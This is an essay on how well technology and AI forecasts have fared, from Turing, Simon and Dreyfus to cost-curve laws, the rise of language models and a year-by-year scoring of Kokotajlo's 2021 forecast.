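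Fye and colleagues also separated whether an event happened from when it happened. Experts had the highest share of forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods were better at predicting timing. If this holds generally, a panel of experts is a better guide to whether a technology will arrive than to when. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes an extension of the work to 1,055 forecasts. Short-range forecasts and those based on numerical trends again did better, but the researchers could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

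Both Fye's team and Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This seems to contradict the impression in *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on wide reading rather than counting, that futurists are often too optimistic about dates. The two may be compatible, because researchers can't measure a forecast's error in years until the event happens. The most over-optimistic forecasts are therefore missing from the comparison.

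### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree about futurists

Karnofsky chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb Research looked through 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction, and graded each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous. It also rated how surprising each prediction was when it was made. Asimov got 10 of his 21 difficult predictions right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky calls the three writers' record "fine" overall, impressive for Asimov and bad for Heinlein.

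The programmer Dan Luu judged a different group much more harshly. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* cites Luu's analysis as a sign that people dispute the value of such scores. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that none had a good record. Of those who had made enough precise predictions to grade, Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. A business partner of Kurzweil's had credited him with 86%, but Luu graded the list of predictions the partner cited and got 7%.

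Karnofsky and Luu studied different people and also graded them differently. Karnofsky left ambiguous results and near misses out of the percentages, while Luu argues that near misses should count as misses. If both kinds count as misses, Asimov's score falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. Luu would also have thrown out some of the hits, including a remark that computers "may well" do something, because no outcome could have proved it wrong.

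Karnofsky and Luu disagree even about the same ratings of Kurzweil's predictions. Volunteers graded 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a five-step scale from true to false. Karnofsky reports that "false" and "weakly false" grades outnumbered the favorable ones by almost three to one, and calls Kurzweil's overall record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu averaged the grades for each prediction, and only three came out as plainly true.

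Arb was not always lenient. A reader of Karnofsky's essay on the forum LessWrong noticed that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

Karnofsky's and Luu's numbers reflect different purposes. Karnofsky wants to know whether a thoughtful person can say anything useful about the world in fifty years, and for that purpose a 40% success rate on surprising claims is encouraging. Luu wants to know whose methods to trust, and anyone who planned around Kurzweil's list would have been wrong more than nine times in ten. Luu's numbers are the better guide for someone who has to act on a particular prediction.

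Luu also looked at a few people who did much better, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who scored about 50%. Luu credits their deep knowledge of the subject, which may be right, although Wise found no such benefit. But Luu picked these people because he remembered them as accurate, so the selection problem applies here too.

### Why even whole collections are weak evidence

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much it could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed the existing studies, including the Mullins study he had commissioned, and concluded that he could learn little from them.

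Mullins's first complaint is vague wording. In 1964 the RAND experts predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. They also expected the army to have a light, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed they were misreading that forecast. Other forecasts were precise but could not be checked because nobody had published the right figures for the right year.

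Muehlhauser also objects that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Nobody asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time, so we can't tell how hard the questions were. Mullins reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser does not find that model of guessing convincing. Many forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers. The studies were not experiments, so we can't tell from them what made one forecast better than another. People who forecast for a living today may also have training in calibration that those of the 1960s lacked.

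Another weakness is that the judges know what happened, and hindsight bias may lead them to read a later invention into a vague old sentence. Hindsight can also work against the forecaster. Arb's scorers had to guess how surprising a prediction was at the time, and a correct prediction tends to look less surprising to someone who knows it came true.

Language models could make this kind of scoring much less work. Arb's project took about eight weeks. When Spicer had OpenAI's o1 model extract the predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles, it found ten of the fourteen that Arb had found, and seven of those ten got the same score as Arb's. But a language model's training data also includes how things turned out, so automating the work does not remove hindsight.

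Finally, the collections include little evidence of the technologies that forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since an army may suffer more from failing to foresee a new weapon than from waiting for one that never comes. Forecasters could be right on all 81 predictions and still miss the most important technology of the period.

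### What cost trends predict

Cost forecasts avoid several of these problems because nobody has to interpret a price. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given year, used it to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for many cutoff years.

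One of the formulas is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time:

C = C₀e^(−mt)

Here C₀ is the cost at the start, t the number of years since then and m the rate of decline. Another is Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. In it, cost falls as a power of x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

C = Bx^(−w)

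B is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how fast producers learn. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. The two were close because total output also tends to grow exponentially. If total output x grows as e^(gt), then x^(−w) shrinks as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. In the example, total output that grows by 25% a year would make the cost fall by about 7% a year, and no one could tell from the data whether time or experience was responsible. The two forecasts differ only if the growth of output changes. If a government suddenly paid for twice as many solar panels, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in their cost, while the Moore's law forecast would stay the same.

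Each technology's price fairly often keeps changing at its own rate, but neither law implies that everything gets cheaper. Solar modules have fallen in price by about 10% a year since 1980, while the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and nuclear electricity became more expensive after the first plants opened.

Cost curves are a poor guide to new capabilities mainly because each curve starts after the technology exists. Nobody could plot the price of a solar cell before somebody had made one, so all 62 technologies had already been invented, which is the step a forecaster of AGI is trying to date. A forecaster can instead follow the cost of an ingredient, such as computing, but can get a date from it only by knowing how much of the ingredient the new technology requires.

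Price also doesn't determine what people will do with a product. In 1998 Dixon foresaw roughly how cheap telephone lines would become and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Instead, people bought mobile phones and sent their data over a single line.

### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and measured each one by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. It found ten clear jumps of more than a century, including the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive energy per kilogram, and a material found in 1987 to superconduct at a much higher temperature than any known before. The list shows that a long, steady trend can break without any sign in the earlier data, but it can't show how common such breaks are, because the group went looking for them.

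Whether progress shows a jump can depend on what one measures. Before 1919 the fastest Atlantic crossing took about four and a half days by ship, and shipbuilders had been shortening it slowly for decades. In June of that year, in another of the ten cases, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Their aircraft, a modified bomber, was not unusually fast, but engineers had gradually increased the range of aeroplanes until it exceeded the width of the ocean. A forecaster who extrapolated the crossing times of ships would have put a 16-hour passage more than a century too late, but could probably have come within a few years by following the range of aeroplanes, because the required distance was known.

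## Predictions of machine intelligence from 1950 to 2015

Scientists have published predictions of when machines will become intelligent since 1950. Enough of the predicted dates have passed that many people believe AI researchers have always promised too much. That reputation comes mostly from a few famous statements, the earliest by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the others to read them in context for a study of past AI forecasts.

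| Made | By | Prediction | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Machines will fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time in five minutes | about 2000 | Shown in 2025 |
| 1957 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | "a really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972–1989 | Missed |
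| 1960, often dated 1965 | Simon | Machines capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
| 1965 | Good | Probably an "ultraintelligent machine" within the century | 2000 | Missed |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | about 1997 | Missed |
| 2011 | Shane Legg | 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | Open |

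### What the optimists expected

In Turing's imitation game, now known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports experiments that used his five-minute limit. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. In the same experiments, they took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, so Turing's bar of 30% was not high.

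He also made a much more cautious prediction. On BBC radio in 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said that it would take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. If the 2025 result counts as a pass on those terms, Turing was about 25 years too optimistic in 1950 and at least 27 years too pessimistic in 1952. (Five minutes may be too short for the test he had in mind on the radio.)

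Turing thought the machine would need a memory of about a billion binary digits, about 6,000 times what the Manchester computer of 1950 could hold. Llama-3.1-405B, which did about as well as the real people in Jones and Bergen's experiments, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. Stored at 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times as much memory as Turing predicted.

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) thought ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on at least one of several problems, such as language, abstraction or self-improvement. This was a more modest claim than solving AI in one summer, which people sometimes say the founders of the field expected to do. They also thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs rather than a lack of computing power. Fifty years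 later, John McCarthy said the workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than they had thought.

Besides chess, Simon and Newell made three other predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes them: a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, it would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, their talk drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. In 1996, 29 years after the deadline, a program settled an open question in algebra, the Robbins conjecture. The prediction about psychology never came true.

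Muehlhauser doubts that Simon's "any work that a man can do" meant human-level machines in general, because Simon went on to say that people would keep their comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people could keep those jobs even if machines were capable of all of them, because comparative advantage is about who does which job most economically. The context therefore qualifies Simon's forecast about employment but not his forecast about capability.

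Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, was more careful. He thought a useful artificial brain was "odds on" within a hundred years, and his estimate of 20 years applied only if one was built in that time. In 1970 he predicted an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so after eleven years of research his expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24.

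In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. This is the most extreme prediction of the period and the least reliably sourced. Minsky denied it at once, and the journalist, Brad Darrach, made mistakes elsewhere, such as calling Turing "Ronald" and writing that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had agreed with McCarthy's range of four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no trace of him endorsing it before 1981, so hindsight may have distorted his memory. Minsky's forecast of 1967 is genuine, however, and it proved wrong.

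Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview with Alexander Kruel that he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028, whereas Good had moved his predicted date later as it approached.

### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the best-known early attack on these expectations, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). It described a repeated pattern of early success, then optimism, then unexpected difficulty. In machine translation, for example, researchers had quickly built mechanical dictionaries and assumed that good translation would soon follow, although they had solved only the easiest problems. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years.

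Dreyfus blamed a mistaken belief that all intelligent activities differ only in complexity. He thought programs could handle rote association and simple formal systems, such as logic, and make a little progress on complex ones, such as chess. Everyday activity was different because nobody can list in advance what might matter. Someone betting on a horse may need to know that it is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such fact, but if it ignored them it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. He therefore called everyday activity, including understanding ordinary language, "totally intractable" for digital computers.

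Dreyfus was right that the methods of the 1960s would not produce machine intelligence, and about why machine translation had stalled, but he was wrong about digital computers, which now translate, converse and pass for human in Turing's game. Muehlhauser reads him as objecting only to computers programmed with the explicit rules of the time. That reading is generous, since Dreyfus wrote that the digital computer lacks tolerance for ambiguity "by definition". But Dreyfus also quoted with approval a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that a better machine might have no single component with a simple, describable job. Neural networks fit that description, though they are programs running on ordinary digital chips rather than the new kind of machine Dreyfus called for.

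James Lighthill, an authority on fluid dynamics, reviewed the field in 1972 for Britain's main funder of university science. In his report, *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. His main explanation was the "combinatorial explosion", the growth in the number of possible combinations as a program handles more facts. He wrote that programs worked only when people had supplied a lot of detailed knowledge of a narrow problem, and that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". After the report, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

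In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. But Lighthill's forecast was better than those of the scientists who had written to him. Some of them thought that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines cleverer than people were possible by 2000. Lighthill reported a general view, which proved correct, that broad systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic for the twentieth century. He refused to speculate beyond that.

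His judgments of particular methods look poor in hindsight. He said handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s, near the end of his 25-year forecast period, banks were using a neural network to read the amounts on millions of handwritten checks. He also saw little future in programs that learn, except on very small problems.

### Why chess took too long and Go came too soon

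When Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, the best evidence was a program that had just played two "passable amateur games". One Soviet scientist called the forecast conservative. Dreyfus reports that in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program that Newell and Simon had written with their colleague J. C. Shaw. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost a game to one. The computer scientist Seymour Papert mocked him for this under the headings "Computers Can't Play Chess" and "Nor Can Dreyfus" in his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

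By 1972, according to Lighthill, the best programs played at the level of English county club players, and chess masters beat them easily. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after Simon predicted that a computer would be champion within ten. By then the date was no great surprise. In 1990 Ray Kurzweil had extrapolated the steady rise in computers' chess ratings and expected a computer to beat the champion by 1998.

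Go was harder for the methods that had worked in chess. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250. To look four moves ahead, a program that tries every move must examine 35⁴, or 1.5 million, sequences in chess and 250⁴, or 3.9 billion, in Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that beating the best players might take ten years. Nick Bostrom made a similar estimate because programs were improving by about one rank a year.

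DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. The company kept this secret until January 2016, so at the end of 2015 the public still expected such a win to be a long way off. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, then predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1 in March 2016. He had judged the program by its October games, and it had improved a great deal in the five months since.

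*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes "grind", progress that comes from enough work and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. People forecast grind fairly well but insight badly, which helps to explain why the two errors ran in opposite directions. The paper's example of an insight whose timing would be very hard to predict is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Simon was counting on insight. He thought researchers were close to understanding how people solve problems and could soon program a computer to do the same. That understanding did not come in time, and Deep Blue won mostly by grind, searching about 200 million positions a second.

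The Go forecasters expected programs to keep improving at the existing rate, but DeepMind used a new method. DeepMind trained neural networks on human games, and then on games the program played against itself, until they could pick out the few moves worth examining. Similar networks had transformed image recognition in 2012, and DeepMind had Google's computers to run them. Kurzweil and Bostrom both extended a steady trend to a known threshold. Kurzweil's chess forecast was right to within a year, but Bostrom's Go forecast was about eight years too late because the method changed.

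The forecasters' circumstances probably mattered too. Simon was promoting his own program in a field with no history of failure, while Coulom had watched decades of slow progress. But two games are not enough to show that AI forecasters in general have gone from too much optimism to too little.

### What 95 predictions have in common

Armstrong and Sotala tried to look beyond famous examples. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster assigned a 50% likelihood, or the median expert's answer in a group. If someone predicted only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI,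 he used that date unchanged.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that the predictions of 62 experts looked almost the same as those of 33 non-experts, and that both looked like 15 older predictions that had already failed. Commentators took this to mean that AI researchers know no more than non-experts about when AI will arrive.

That comparison was a mistake. Katja Grace noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person had reached a prediction. One possible entry in that column was "expert authority", which applied to 62 predictions, exactly the number of supposed experts. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Sotala (2016),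 in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version that leaves out duplicates, survey results and entries that were not about general AI. This cut the number of predictions from 95 to 65 but left the median date at 2030. The table combines Armstrong's recount for Grace with AI Impacts' median dates, which are based on a slightly different reading of each prediction.

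| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in 75 years or more | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ, although some are tiny, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. These differences do not show which group knows more. People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, so AGI researchers would be optimistic even if they had learned nothing from their work about when it will arrive.

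Another of the original findings still holds because it does not depend on who counts as an expert. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The usual explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far away to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. But the same cluster would appear if people made their predictions at about the same time and sincerely expected AI around 2030. If the usual explanation is right, the predicted wait should stay the same as the decades pass. AI Impacts found that people before and after 2000 predicted similar waits, but this is weak evidence because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

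Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between predicted arrival and expected death were spread evenly over sixty years, about 18% would fall in that range by chance. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017), so the idea is probably false.

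The collection also draws on a narrower range of people than its size suggests. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions and found 5 from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from Kruel's interviews. (He counts 29 others, but these figures leave only 19.) People who volunteer a date in public may also be the ones with something exciting to say. AI Impacts compared their predictions with those of similar people who had answered surveys, and the survey dates were roughly a decade later.

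### Whether the field always promised too much

Muehlhauser found that optimism was strongest from about 1956 to 1973 and that only some early researchers expressed it. AI Impacts' six predictions from before 1980 all gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). But the collection has just three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power. Investors were wildly enthusiastic in the early 1980s, but mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied specialists' decisions in one narrow area. Senior researchers warned at a panel in 1984 that the excitement could end in an "AI winter".

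Other scientists were unconvinced even in the early years. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. When Minsky offered to bet at a 1961 discussion that a computer of the day could read print faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. In 1972, when researchers first surveyed computer scientists about human-level machines, 42% expected such machines to take more than fifty years.

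Muehlhauser may go a little too far in defending the optimists. Most early papers gave no date, but their authors were not necessarily skeptics. Lighthill, who consulted many people in the field, wrote that researchers had entered it around 1950 and 1960 "with high hopes", and that most now confessed to disappointment. He added that the published predictions had gone further than the majority expected. Probably many early researchers were too hopeful and only a few gave dates.

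The overpromising was real, and Dreyfus and Lighthill complained about it at the time. But hindsight makes it seem that experts always overpromised, because people remember Simon's deadline, which he missed badly, and few have heard of Pierce. Armstrong's *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* introduced a later paper that examined five well-known cases. A reader objected that experts who made very cautious claims in the 1960s would not have become famous. The reply was that overconfidence also appears in conference polls, where people are not selected for fame. That is a fair answer about overconfidence, but it does not show that predictions always err in the same direction, and predictions about Go did not.

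How readers judge Dreyfus's 1965 critique depends heavily on when they read it. In 2016, Muehlhauser found it largely correct and "quite impressive in hindsight". He guessed that it would have persuaded him at the time, but admitted that he could never know what it was like to read it without knowing about the next fifty years. A reader in 2026, when computers can translate letters, is more likely to notice that Dreyfus called such work intractable.

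## Which route to general AI was expected and which was taken

Dreyfus and Lighthill criticized methods that researchers had already tried. People who still believed in general AI had to suggest what would work instead. Before about 2018, they usually proposed writing down human knowledge, copying the brain, or training agents with rewards. Only a few expected much from programs that learn to predict text, but such programs became the basis of the leading systems of 2026.

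### Hand-written knowledge, copied brains and rewards

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by having people type it in. The expert systems of the time could be impressive within their specialty but failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed a lack of general knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. They thought this also explained why machine learning had made so little progress. People understand new things by comparing them with what they already know, and a program that knows almost nothing can't do this. Lenat's team therefore planned to spend a decade building a large store of knowledge to make later learning easier.

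The work was slow, partly because ordinary sentences are ambiguous. The team found six things that "Grebes have small wings" could mean. For example, the wings might be short in absolute terms, compared with those of other water birds, or for the size of a grebe's body. Each meaning needed its own notation. A decade later, in a second article called *CYC*, Lenat (1995) estimated that the project had taken a person-century of work and produced about a million hand-written facts and rules. That is about 10,000 per person per year, or 40 per working day.

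Cyc never became generally intelligent, but its founders were partly right, because language models also need broad knowledge before they can learn a new task from a few examples. Language models get that knowledge from text, though, without anyone having to choose between the possible meanings of each sentence.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, described a different plan, which was to scan a brain in fine detail and run a software model of it. They thought this would not require a theory of intelligence, only knowledge of the brain's parts, how they connect, and the rules by which they change from moment to moment. They believed emulation had a well-defined goal that seemed reachable by extending existing technology. In AI, by contrast, nobody had "any clear metric of how far we are from success".

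Supporters of brain emulation were right about AI, but AI still advanced faster than emulation. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Fusion researchers had already found that a precisely defined goal can still be a long way off. One idea from the emulation plan did apply to language models, which engineers built without understanding how they produce their answers.

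DeepMind relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. In 2013 it presented a neural network that had learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Games offer unlimited practice, an exact score and varied problems, so an agent might have to become general to master enough of them. AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 made this look like the leading route. That December OpenAI released Universe, software for training a single agent on more than a thousand games, websites and other programs.

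In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered five paths to an intelligence far above the human level: AI, brain emulation, biological improvement of people, links between brains and computers, and better-organized networks of people. He thought AI might well reach it first, and that having several paths made success more likely. He discussed AI that would imitate evolution, borrow from the brain or improve its own code, but he did not single out text prediction.

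### How text prediction became the main route

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an annual contest to name the objects in photographs. Its five guesses missed the right name for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Most specialists had been hand-designing the visual features that a program should look for. Hinton, Yann LeCun and a few others had kept working on neural networks while the approach was unfashionable, expecting more data and computing to help.

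LeCun also came close to predicting what followed. At a conference in December 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake. Learning to predict without human labels was the cake itself, learning from labeled examples was the icing, and learning by reward was the cherry. Six years later companies trained chatbots in much this way, first to predict text, then to copy examples written by people, and finally to earn rewards. But LeCun was mainly thinking of predicting video, and he became a leading critic of relying on language models.

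In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a kind of neural network in which each word of a text can draw directly on every other word. Because a transformer handles the words at the same time instead of one after another, engineers can train it on far more text. The researchers built it for translation and planned to try it on images, audio and video next. Their paper made no claim about general intelligence.

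Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general AI, had seen the value of text prediction in 2006, when he offered prize money for compressing part of Wikipedia. If a program gives the next character a probability p, it can store that character in

log₂(1/p)

binary digits, so the best predictor makes the smallest file. A program that knows some geography will need fewer digits for the end of a sentence about the capital of France. Hutter argued that compressing text well is closely related to acting intelligently. But his rules limited memory and running time and counted the program's own size, which ruled out anything like a modern language model. He had identified a useful goal for training and excluded the scale that made it work.

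OpenAI found early evidence for the idea in 2017. It trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and one unit came to track whether a review was favorable, although nobody had labeled the reviews. The company's first transformer of this type, GPT, followed in 2018. In *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), Shevlin, Vold and colleagues wrote that AI systems still lacked key features of biological intelligence and that it was an open question whether researchers could overcome this.

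In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published measurements of how prediction improves with scale. Let L be the average of log(1/p) over a test text, so that a lower L means better prediction, and let C be the training compute. They found roughly

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute therefore lowers L by about 11%, and halving L takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. The formula gave companies a reason to spend more, because they could estimate how much better a larger model would predict text. It did not tell them what the model would be able to do. GPT-3, which appeared four months later, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

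Even then, many researchers did not think the route was settled. Undark's *The Long Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) described a dispute in June of that year, less than six months before ChatGPT came out. It concerned Gato, a DeepMind transformer that could chat, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. Some researchers thought that such systems already provided the blueprint for AGI and only needed to be made larger. The psychologist Gary Marcus called this view "Scaling-Uber-Alles".

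Reinforcement learning returned to prominence in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training such models. The model attempts many problems in mathematics and programming, a program checks the final answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. On a hard high-school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Companies then used similar training to produce agents that browse the web and write software. People who had expected reinforcement learning to matter were right, but it worked best on models that had first learned from text.

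### What "The Bitter Lesson" predicted

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why this approach won. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods using a lot of computing eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Adding knowledge helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computing becomes cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

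His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, some teams programmed in what they knew about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to teams whose programs used statistics and much more computation.

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" mentioned neither language models nor text prediction, though OpenAI had announced GPT-2 a month earlier and the essay is now easy to read as a prediction of ChatGPT. He recommended search and learning, and praised programs that learn by playing against themselves. A company that followed his advice in 2019 could reasonably have put all its money into game-playing agents. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn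 from experience to overtake them.

Anyone could have made Sutton's general argument, that methods using more computing win, before he did. Deep Blue had won at chess by brute force in 1997, and forecasters had been using the growth of computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive since the 1980s. But the founders of the field thought in 1955 that the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, and Lenat's team thought in 1985 that it was a lack of knowledge. Sutton's four examples could not show how often his rule fails, because the method that used more computing had already won in all of them, and he did not discuss projects that used a lot of computing and failed.

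The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). People still build a good deal into these systems. Sutton noted that vision networks use convolution, a design that looks for the same pattern in every part of an image. People also designed the transformer, and without it the same computing would have achieved less. Sutton's lesson is good advice about which ingredient will matter, but it is no guide to which general method to use or when it will work.

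### A forecast from 2021, scored year by year

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an imagined history of the next five years. He wrote what he expected in 2022, assumed it had happened, and went on to 2023 in the same way. He expected reality to diverge from his story quickly. The story is an unusually good test of foresight because it is detailed and he published it more than a year before ChatGPT.

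| Year | What he described | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots that are fun but erratic, and that intellectuals consider shallow | Right; ChatGPT came out in November |
| 2023 | Training that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, with revenue covering it in about a year | Mostly right; costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year |
| 2024 | A largest training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | About right |
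| 2024 | Fading hype, slower growth in users and an easing chip shortage | Wrong |
| 2024 | A flood of effective AI propaganda | Mostly wrong, as far as anyone can tell |
| 2025 | AI that plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Happened in 2022, though the human players did not know they faced a machine |
| 2025 | Less interest in larger models than in letting them run longer before answering | Right |
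| 2026 | AI assistants that do serious economic work | Right |
| 2026 | An internet split into political territories, some with their own software | Wrong |

He also referred in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024. Kamala Harris did become the Democratic candidate that year, but she lost.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) scored 35 of the forecast's claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or unclear, and 7 wrong. The fully right share fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Claims about technology generally did better than claims about society. The scorer spent about an hour scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on another forecast.

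Even careful readers can score the same claim differently. Kokotajlo wrote that companies would train nothing substantially bigger in 2024, and the 2025 evaluation rated this one of his most impressive predictions. In an interview in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) told him that the prediction had not come true, and he agreed.

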